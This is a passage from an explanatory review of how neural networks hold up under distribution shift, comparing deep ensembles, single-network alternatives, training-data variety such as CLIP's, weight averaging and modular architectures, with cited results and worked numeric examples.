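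The spread is useful only if the members differ. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and the final weights depend on the starting ones. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, argued that different random starts lead to solutions that differ in the functions they compute as well as in their weights. Methods that vary the weights around a single solution explore much less. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, describe this diversity of functions as a leading explanation for the success of deep ensembles.

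In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested how much the separate starts contribute. They trained deep ensembles of five small image classifiers, whose members end up in different basins (regions of weights with low training error). For comparison, they built ensembles whose members shared the early part of training and then continued separately, which keeps them in one basin. Both kinds had the same total training budget.

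| Test set | Average member of the deep ensemble | Ensemble within one basin | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

The one-basin ensembles got most of the gain on CIFAR-10, the easiest task, but only 53% of it on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. Lion and colleagues then trained networks within one basin to imitate the members of a deep ensemble, which closed much of the gap. Good ensembles can therefore exist within one basin, but varied members are much easier to find from separate random starts. These figures are for ordinary test images, so they show that different starts produce useful variety, but not how that variety changes under shift.

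Zamyatin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much ensemble members' predictions differed with and without shift. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. For deep ensembles it was 0.037 on ordinary test images, 0.176 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.277 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes. Abe and colleagues also found that members' predictions differed more on shifted images, although they dispute that this adds much to the uncertainty that single networks already express.

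### Deep ensembles in practice

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) made the method standard with *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. At the time, the leading way to estimate a network's uncertainty was to learn a probability distribution over its weights, a Bayesian approach that is often slow and hard to implement. They proposed a deep ensemble as a simpler alternative, with five networks by default. Each network trains on all the data in its own random order, using a loss, such as log loss or the Brier score, that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

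The networks can also be trained on adversarial examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, an older technique that trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and found that it made results worse. With N draws from N training examples, the chance of missing a given example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each network would be trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Starting the networks from different random weights gives them enough variety without this loss of data.

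When the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If each of the three temperature networks gives a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the ensemble's variance is 4 + 14 = 18, a standard deviation of about 4.2 degrees. The true temperature is 3.5 standard deviations from the prediction of the network that gave 27, but less than half a standard deviation from the ensemble's prediction of 22.

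Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 noisy examples of y = x³ and found that combining them improved predictions most at points far from the examples. On standard benchmarks, they found the ensembles' uncertainty estimates at least as good as those of approximate Bayesian networks.

The evidence that made deep ensembles the usual baseline for work on shift came from a larger comparison. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several other methods:

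- Temperature scaling rescales a trained network's confidence so that it matches accuracy on held-out familiar data.
- Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units while it makes predictions, and averages the results of several such runs.
- Stochastic variational inference is an approximate Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights.

The experiments used 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, with test images distorted in 16 ways at five intensities. Every method lost accuracy and calibration as the distortion grew. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift. They were also the best calibrated at stronger distortions, though all methods were about equally well calibrated at mild ones. Temperature scaling, a correction fitted to familiar data, did well on familiar images, but its calibration error rose sharply with the distortion.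 Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain.

Ensembles were not best on every test. On rotated and displaced images of handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference had the best Brier score under large shifts, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. When Ovadia and colleagues took networks trained on digits and tested them on a completely different dataset, most methods still made highly confident predictions.

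In Zamyatin and colleagues' results, this benefit is more in calibration than in accuracy. Between ordinary images and the highest level of corruption, a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, a loss of 38.3 points, and a deep ensemble's fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, a loss of 37.7. Expected calibration error at the highest level was 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the ensemble. The ensemble's confidence therefore matched its accuracy better, but the two still differed by about 21 points on average.

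### Predictions from different cues

Ensemble members that all use the same pixels as input can fail together when those pixels change. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) therefore gave each member a different version of the image. A drawing of the edges in a photograph, for example, changes little when the photograph gets darker. Their networks estimated properties of indoor scenes, such as the depth of each pixel or the direction each surface faces.

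1. Fixed formulas turn the photograph into seven other images, called middle domains. They include two kinds of edge map, a greyscale copy, a blurred copy and a sharpened copy.
2. A separate network makes predictions from each of these images, and an eighth makes predictions from the original photograph. Each network outputs an estimate and an uncertainty for every pixel.
3. Further training on images distorted by noise and blur teaches each network to give a high uncertainty where its error is large, while keeping its estimates nearly unchanged. The researchers left these two distortions out of the main tests.
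4. A formula merges the eight estimates for each pixel. It weights each one by 1/σ², where σ is the network's uncertainty for that pixel.

Suppose the network that uses edges estimates that a wall is 2 metres away, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the network that uses the original photograph estimates 3 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Their weights are 100 and 4, so the merged estimate is (100 × 2 + 4 × 3)/104, or about 2.04 metres. A plain average would be 2.5 metres. The method works if the distortion leaves at least one cue usable and the uncertainties show which one.

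The merged estimates had lower errors than a deep ensemble of the same size across 11 distortions absent from the training data. Both kinds of ensemble improved as Yeo and colleagues added members, but the deep ensemble levelled off much sooner. The deep ensemble's spread also stopped growing beyond a certain point, even though its errors kept increasing. The most helpful cue depended on the distortion. For example, the blurred copy helped most with noise, and the sharpened copy helped most with reduced contrast.

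The contrast was sharper on images that an attacker had altered to cause errors. Under the strongest attack, the error in estimated depth was 9.80 for a single network, 10.52 for the deep ensemble and 6.75 for the cross-domain ensemble. Adding ten more members trained on the same pixels would probably not help much, because an alteration that misleads one tends to mislead the others.

To check whether the extra training on uncertainty explained the advantage, Yeo and colleagues gave deep ensembles the same training and merging rule. The cross-domain ensembles still did better. In a separate test on ImageNet, they dropped the extra training and the weighting, and averaged eight ResNet-50 networks of each kind.

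| System | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-50 | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Cross-domain ensemble | 21.6% | 67.9 |

The two ensembles are almost equally accurate on clean images, so their difference on corrupted ones is hard to attribute to better ordinary performance. Compared with the single network, the deep ensemble reduces clean error by 12% but mean corruption error by only 8%, while the cross-domain ensemble reduces both by 11%. The ensemble whose members were designed to use different evidence therefore kept its advantage over the single network under shift, while the one that relied on random starts alone lost part of it. However, these shifts were mainly synthetic distortions of a kind that image filters can counteract. An edge map would not obviously help with a new hospital's patients, and anyone building such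 an ensemble for another task has to find cues that suit it.

### Ensembles from one trained network

Training five or ten networks often takes too much compute, so researchers have looked for ways to get varied predictions from one. In BatchEnsemble, a popular attempt, all members share one set of weights, and each member multiplies the rows and columns of each weight matrix by its own learned factors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need 1,008,000 parameters, compared with four million for four separate networks.

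Zamyatin and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10. The last three columns below are for images with the strongest corruption, and disagreement is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | none |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
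| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, and it performed much like a single network. Its inventors had reported stronger results, but they used larger networks and trained them for longer. Zamyatin and colleagues think the stronger results came largely from the larger networks. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one trained network, was as accurate as the deep ensemble on corrupted images but less well calibrated.

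Another low-compute approach puts several output layers on one frozen network. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains why this can fail. The output layers all receive the same features and learn from the same labels with the same loss, so they can end up making similar predictions even when their weights differ. The paper proposes a training objective that rewards the output layers for behaving differently on unfamiliar data.

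Quint gets variety from a finished network without training it again. Perturb-and-Correct works in three steps.

1. Add a random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Refit the next layer, by least squares, so that on a sample of the training inputs its outputs match those of the original network as closely as possible. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
3. Repeat with new random changes to get more members, and combine their predictions.

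A very small network shows why the members then agree on familiar inputs. Its one hidden unit adds two features, a and b, and the next layer passes the sum on unchanged. Suppose a and b are always equal in the training data. One random change creates a new member whose hidden unit computes a + 3b, and another creates a member whose hidden unit computes 3a + b. Both changes double the unit's output on the training data, so the refitted layer halves it. For a familiar input with a = b = 2, the original network and the two new members all return 4. For an unfamiliar input with a = 4 and b = 0, the original returns 4 and the new members return 2 and 6.

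The same example shows a limit. If a = b = 100, all three networks return 200, however far that input is from the training data. The members disagree only when an input breaks a pattern the correction relied on, and Quint notes that some shifts do not break any such pattern.

Quint tested whether uncertainty estimates from Perturb-and-Correct could separate familiar CIFAR-10 images from those of other datasets. The AUC, the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, was 0.916 for similar-looking datasets and 0.951 for very different ones. A deep ensemble of five networks got 0.911 and 0.946, but was more accurate on ordinary images, at 96.6% against 95.6%. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds and Perturb-and-Correct added at most about 100, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500.

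The method also works at a larger scale. For an ImageNet classifier with 86.6 million parameters, calibration error fell from 0.091 to 0.054, while accuracy fell slightly, from 81.1% to 80.8%. Quint also adjusted the ensemble's overall confidence on familiar data, which may explain some of the improvement in calibration. The method detected images very different from the training data with an AUC of 0.879, but a score that measures an image's distance from the training data inside a single network reached 0.926.

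The results were most uneven on simulated robots. Quint trained networks on data from expert controllers to predict how 11 kinds of robot would move, then tested them on random movements. Perturb-and-Correct was the best of six methods at detecting this shift on nine of the robots. In a separate run, its AUC was 0.998 on a four-legged robot and 0.343 on a humanoid. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so on the humanoid the method tended to assign lower uncertainty to unfamiliar movements than to familiar ones.

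### Ensembles and equally costly single models

A deep ensemble probably outperforms its best member as well as its average one. In tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, the ensemble got 57.5% of the most corrupted images right. The variation between training runs implies that the best of five single networks would typically get about 56.5% right. Members that differ only in their random start are close in quality, so none is likely to be far ahead of the average. If the members differed greatly in quality, the best one could easily outperform the ensemble.

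It is harder to establish whether an ensemble beats a single model of the same total size. To test whether their ensembles did better simply because they had more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in single networks with and without dropout. At medium and high levels of distortion, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. This suggests that combining separately trained networks helps in a way that extra width doesn't. But doubling the filters throughout a network only roughly quadruples its parameters, while the ensembles had ten times as many parameters as a single member. Abe and colleagues later found that suitably larger single models do match ensembles under shift.

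The methods that need less training save less computation overall than their training times suggest, because they still have to run every member to make a prediction. With the same number of members, Perturb-and-Correct took 7.53 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and a deep ensemble took 7.26. A hospital that scores a few hundred patients an hour can ignore the extra computation, but a company that runs a large model for millions of users can't. For the same amount of computation, deep ensembles have practical advantages, since their members can train in parallel on separate machines and need little extra tuning. Abe and colleagues, who doubt that ensembles are any more robust than a larger network of equal accuracy, still consider them a convenient way to improve performance.

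## The case for a better-trained single model

People who favour single models accept that averaging helps. They think it helps by making a system more accurate in general, and that a larger network of the same accuracy would hold up just as well on unfamiliar data. To do better, they would change the training data rather than combine more models.

### Accuracy on the line

The argument rests on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues documented in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They tested more than 3,000 trained models on familiar and on shifted data. The models included modern neural networks and much older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours, which labels an image by looking up the most similar training images. When the team plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, the points fell close to a straight line for many shifts.

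| Training data and shift | Models | Variation the line explains (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, same classes from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet, re-collected test set (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
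| Wildlife cameras in new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the share of the training set it received (from 1% to 80%) only moved it along the line. A line fitted to older methods, such as nearest neighbours, predicted a deep network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 fairly well, even though nearest neighbours and a deep network have almost nothing in common as designs. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues does not imply this pattern, because it only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, and a model could fall anywhere within that limit.

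Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the inputs of each class form a round cloud in d dimensions, with centre yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

So m is the probit of its accuracy. Now suppose a shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. The probit of the new accuracy is

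m′ = (α/γ)·m + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random step. In d dimensions it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000, so the second term almost vanishes. This leaves a straight line whose slope, α/γ, depends only on the shift, not on how the classifier was trained. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

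Averaging the scores of five linear classifiers gives another linear classifier, so in this model an ensemble is on the same line as its members. It is higher on that line only if averaging has brought its weights closer to the direction of μ.

The derivation assumes that the weights carry no information about Δ. This assumption could fail if extra training data from elsewhere contains hints about the shift, which could lift a model above the line. It could also fail if an adversary who knows the weights chooses the shift to exploit them.

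### Ensembles on the same line

Abe and colleagues tested whether real ensembles behave this way. They took 137 CIFAR-10 models from Miller's team, covering 32 architectures, and the 78 standard ImageNet models that Taori's team collected. They built four-network deep ensembles from ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures.

The ensembles fell on the single models' line. Lines fitted separately to the single models and the ensembles had coefficients that differed by at most 1%, and on ImageNetV2 each line explained more than 99% of the variation in error. Log loss and the Brier score also showed no visible difference between ensembles and single models that performed equally well on familiar data. This matters because much of the earlier evidence for ensembles, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, came from such probabilistic scores. Under the strongest synthetic distortions,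 the single models no longer fell neatly on a line, but the ensembles still overlapped with them.

The one partial exception was CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected test set, where ensembles had somewhat lower expected calibration error than you would predict from their scores on familiar data. That didn't recur on the other two pairs of datasets, and expected calibration error follows no clear trend anyway.

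An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1. A wider single network, matched to the ensemble on Brier score, had 94.28% and 86.26%, so both lost about 8 percentage points.

Copies of one architecture may be too alike, so Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles that could mix quite different architectures. They grouped models of similar accuracy and drew four at random from each group to form an ensemble. These ensembles also fell on the line, as did methods that imitate an ensemble inside one network, such as Monte Carlo dropout. However, all these members had learned from the same images. Yeo and colleagues gave each member of their cross-domain ensembles a differently filtered version of each picture, and these ensembles did keep an advantage on synthetic distortions.

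The ensemble and the larger network could have equal averages but improve predictions on different images. To check, Abe and colleagues calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18's Brier score for every image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Those correlations overstate the similarity, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score. Any better system has room to improve on an image that the ResNet-18 gets badly wrong. The comparison with controls is more informative. The improvements of an ensemble and a large network resembled each other about as closely as those of two matched ensembles or two matched single networks, and a statistical test found no significant difference. This gives little sign that averaging corrects a kind of error that a larger network doesn't, though it doesn't prove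 that there is no difference.

### Whether disagreement adds information

Ensembles are also supposed to offer a warning that no single network can give, since their members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a prediction with class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, define uncertainty as

U = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. Then

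U of the averaged prediction = average U of the members + variance of the members' predictions,

where the variance, summed over classes, is the diversity. If one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 90% and another gives it 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. The averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 is diversity.

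If diversity were a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones with the same average member uncertainty. The team compared the two kinds of image at each level of uncertainty, using ten ensembles for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. In most cases diversity was nearly identical, with differences that were a few per cent at most or not statistically significant, although a few combinations of network and heavy synthetic distortion showed a sizeable increase.

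This can be true even though members have been found to disagree more under shift. Suppose that diversity is 0.02 on images the members find easy and 0.10 on images they find hard, whether familiar or shifted. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones are hard, average diversity nearly doubles under shift, from 0.028 to 0.052. But if you already know how uncertain the individual members are about an image, their disagreement tells you nothing more about whether it is shifted.

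Abe and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied the same test to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that does exact Bayesian inference over functions. There, the extra variance on unfamiliar inputs remained after the adjustment. They conclude that one shouldn't treat disagreement between networks as a clean measure of the uncertainty left by the training data.

An ensemble can still be better calibrated than one of its members, as in Zamyatin and colleagues' experiments. The claim here is that a single network as accurate as the ensemble would do about as well. This claim applies only to neural networks large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. Abe and colleagues expect that ensembles of weaker models, such as small decision trees, may behave differently.

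### Varied training data

If neither architecture nor averaging moves a model off the line, something else must explain the few models that rise above it. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and its contrastive loss trains them to give an image and its caption similar representations. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training (zero-shot) by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIP models lose about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

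Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the size of its training set, the mix of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the loss function. Size was the easiest to rule out, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

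To isolate the effect of the captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions using CLIP's method and another on the same images with ordinary labels. Both models followed roughly the same line on most shifts, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone added little or none.

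Some of the phrases used at test time increased effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate, which exposes a weakness in the measure. The team found that mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Under the invented shift that halves the odds of a correct answer, for example, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 90%. If we replace half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes, it gets about 47.5% right on familiar data and 45% under shift, whereas the line predicts only 31% under shift for a model at 47.5%. Its effective robustness has risen from zero to 14 points, even though it is a far worse classifier.

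That left the mixture of images. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training is known to give some robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
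|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels from a simple text search | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness, higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. So captions help indirectly, by letting people assemble a large and varied training set without paying anyone to label it. The variety then makes the models more robust.

These accuracies are low, far below those of the CLIP models that prompted the investigation, so the conclusion may not hold for those models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports the finding of Fang and colleagues but still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Taori and colleagues' warning about extra data also applies, since the web images used to train CLIP may have included some like those in the shifted tests.

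Pretraining on other data doesn't always change the line, either. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks for other tasks. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the networks became more accurate but stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different one. The researchers guess that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a new camera is mounted at a different height. That would help much less with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

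Improving the training data therefore seems to help more than averaging networks. This supports spending on data but doesn't quite support single models, because an engineer can also average several networks trained on varied data.

### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on the original data does not predict its accuracy on the new data. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, and one hospital's slides are held back for testing. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after they averaged each architecture's accuracy over ten training runs, though strong alteration of the training images reduced it. The advice to train a more accurate model is of little use here, because the ordinary test score doesn't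 show which model will do well at a new hospital.

Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, to an r² of 0.44. When the team instead added noise with the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, r² rose to 0.93. This fits their theory, in which a linear relation requires the shift to stretch the data evenly.

Accuracy under shift can even fall as ordinary accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to two common flaws in data, which are wrong labels in the training set (label noise) and many features that have nothing to do with the true label (nuisance features).

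Their simplest example has 300 features. The first carries the signal, and its value is usually near the true label, which is +1 or −1. The other 299 are random noise. In the training set, 20% of the labels are flipped. A classifier can't use the first feature to fit a flipped label, since that feature points to the true one, so it has to put weight on noise features that happen to single out the mislabelled example. A larger training set has more flipped labels, so the classifier relies on more noise features.

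As an illustration with invented weights, suppose the classifier's score is the first feature plus or minus 0.05 times each of 100 nuisance features, and it predicts +1 when the score is positive. On familiar data, each nuisance feature has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1. Together they add noise to the score with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05² × 0.1), or about 0.16. A typical positive example scores around 1, so this noise barely reduces accuracy on familiar data.

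Now the shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.25 in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the typical positive example's score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25, from 1 to −0.25, so the example is misclassified. Negative examples only become more negative, so accuracy falls towards 50%. With a classifier that relied on 20 nuisance features, the score would have fallen by only 0.25 and the example would still have been classified correctly. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data whether or not labels were wrong, but lowered accuracy under shift when labels were wrong.

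Averaging wouldn't help in this example. The training problem has essentially one solution, so retraining from five random starts gives five copies of the same weights.

The example is less worrying because Sanyal and colleagues chose the direction of the shift based on the trained classifier's weights, an adversarial case that Miller and colleagues had already excluded from their theory. As the shift moved closer to a right angle with the weights, the usual positive relation gradually returned.

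They also found the reversal in images. In one test they used satellite photographs with five classes, tied 90% of the training images to a particular pairing of region and class, and gave each label a 50% chance of being corrupted. They then fine-tuned about 400 networks. Among networks that had memorised the training set perfectly, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted test. The relation was positive when no labels were corrupted, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for example because training ended early. Few real datasets have labels that poor, and the reversal can be remedied with cleaner labels or less memorising, which are both ways to train a better single model.

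### Combining models with different training

Every ensemble that Abe and colleagues tested combined models trained on the same dataset. Results can differ when the members have learned from different data, as a method for adapting CLIP shows. Engineers often fine-tune CLIP on photographs from their own application, which raises accuracy on similar photographs but tends to reduce CLIP's original robustness.

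Wortsman and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose keeping both versions and averaging their weights. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the new network has weights

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. When fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, this is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Suppose that on a shifted image the original model scores the right class 3 points above its nearest rival and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. At α = 0.5 the averaged network puts the right class 1 point ahead.

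The equivalence fails with deeper changes, and there is no general reason to expect averaged weights to work. Two networks trained from separate random starts usually end up in different loss basins, and averaging their weights may produce a useless network. But the fine-tuned network started from the original's weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight path between the two.

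Averaging the weights produces a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes this averaging as improving accuracy under shift with no loss on familiar data, and applies it to language models that solve mathematics problems. In that case, the two sets of weights come from early and late in fine-tuning. The early model produces more varied solutions, the late one is more often right at the first attempt, and the average is meant to keep both strengths, which is a different benefit from robustness to shift.

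Averaging outputs can produce the wrong answer when one model is badly overconfident. If a standard model gives the wrong class 99% in a two-class problem, and a model trained to be robust gives the right class 70%, the average probability of the right class is 35.5%, so the ensemble picks the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, propose calibrating each model on familiar data before averaging. If that cut the standard model's confidence in the wrong class to 60%, the average for the right class would be 55%. Calibration fitted to familiar data often fails under shift, as Ovadia and colleagues found for single networks. The method can still work when calibration partly fails, because it needs only the two models' relative confidence to stay about right.

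Lin and colleagues argued in 2023 that such combinations gain from relying on different spurious features, which are cues that predict the label in training but later stop doing so. For example, two models might have to classify a photo of a cow on a beach at dusk as a cow, a camel or a horse. Both give the cow 1 point for its shape, but the first also gives the camel 1.5 points for the sand, and the second gives the horse 1.5 points for the evening light. Each model alone is wrong, but their average scores are 1 for the cow and 0.75 for each of the other animals, so the combination is right.

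This depends on the false cues pointing to different wrong answers. If both models had relied on the sand, the camel would have kept its 1.5 points and won. With only two classes, there is just one wrong answer, so two false cues that are each strong enough to mislead a model would reinforce each other.

The account may also explain why mixing architectures helped so little in Abe and colleagues' tests. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same false cues, whatever their architecture.

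### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Combined and single systems recently competed on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In early February 2026 a composite system by Johan Land led with 72.9%, but laboratories' own models soon passed it.

The sequence is relevant to novelty because every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by recalling labelled examples of it. The sequence is consistent with the view that improvements in the underlying models soon exceed the gains from combining older ones. But it doesn't measure degradation, which would require each system's accuracy on familiar puzzles and on puzzles increasingly unlike them.

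The result also doesn't clearly favor monolithic models, because the laboratories have not disclosed the internals of the systems that took the lead. A product with one name may route its input among many subnetworks, or generate several answers and vote on them.

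## The case for modular architectures

No training set covers every combination of things a system may meet, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten shapes and ten colours make 100 pairs. Adding ten materials and ten backgrounds makes 10,000 combinations from only 40 parts. Advocates of modular architectures therefore want a network to learn the parts separately. If new situations are mostly familiar parts in new arrangements, and each module handles one kind of part, a combination missing from the training data should be no harder than one that was in it.

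### Ten shapes and ten colours

Suppose a system has to name the shape and colour of an object in a picture, and there are ten shapes and ten colours, each numbered from 0 to 9. In the training set, shape 0 appears in colours 0, 1 and 2, shape 1 in colours 1, 2 and 3, and so on, wrapping round so that shape 9 appears in colours 9, 0 and 1. The training set then includes every shape and every colour but only 30 of the 100 possible pairs.

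In the best case, one module receives only the object's outline and classifies its shape, while another receives only its hue and classifies its colour. Each module is trained on examples of all ten of its classes. Neither module's input contains information about whether the shape and colour appeared together in training, so the system should do about as well on the 70 pairs missing from training as on the 30 included in it.

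A monolithic network with one output per pair would fail on all 70 pairs missing from training, because those outputs were never the right answer in training. A fairer comparison gives the network ten outputs for shape and ten for colour. That network can succeed, but colour is a misleading cue to shape in its training data. Each colour occurs with only three shapes, so guessing the shape from the colour is right a third of the time, compared with a tenth for random guessing. On a missing pair, this guess is always wrong because the object's shape is not one of those three. A network that relies on colour whenever an outline is unclear will therefore do better on the training pairs and worse on the missing ones.

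A modular design can do worse than a monolithic network if it divides the work badly. For example, one module might handle every object in colours 0 to 4 and the other every object in colours 5 to 9, with each having to name both shape and colour. In training, shapes 5, 6 and 7 never appear in colours 0 to 4, so the first module has no examples of them. The second has none of shapes 0, 1 and 2. For these 30 pairs of shape and colour, the responsible module has never trained on the shape, whereas the monolithic network has at least trained on all ten shapes.

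Even with the good division, if a red octagon means "stop" but redness and eight sides mean nothing separately, some later part of the system has to learn that combination from examples.

Bahdanau and colleagues showed in 2019 that how well a modular network generalizes can depend heavily on how its modules are arranged. They trained networks to answer questions about the relative position of two letters or digits in an image, leaving many pairings out of the training data. Modular networks handled the missing pairings well when separate modules looked for the two objects and a third compared the results. They did much worse when the modules formed a single chain. Methods that learned the arrangement from data often produced an unsuitable one.

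### Building in the right division

A simple test of the idea uses a function with two inputs. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to reproduce a smooth bump,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)).

The training points all came from the two quadrants where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points came from the two where the signs differ. Training therefore covered positive and negative values of each input, but not the sign combinations used in testing.

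The modular network passed x₁ and x₂ through separate blocks before combining them. A second network had the same number of units but full connections between its layers. A third had the same narrow middle as the modular one but mixed the two inputs in its first layer. All three fitted the training quadrants. The modular network's error was nearly as low in the untrained quadrants, where the other two did far worse. Its blocks had learned to compute x² (up to a scale factor and a constant), which is the right function to reuse. The pattern held when randomly generated wave functions replaced the bump.

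In about two or three of 20 runs, the modular network fitted the training data but got the untrained quadrants badly wrong. In the simplest version of this failure, each block computes x² but gives it the sign of x, and the later layers compute exp(−2|sum|). At (0.5, 0.5), the blocks give 0.25 and 0.25, and the output is exp(−1), or 0.37, which is correct. At (−0.5, −0.5), the sum is −0.5 and the output is again correct. But at (0.5, −0.5), the blocks' outputs cancel and the network gives 1 when it should give 0.37.

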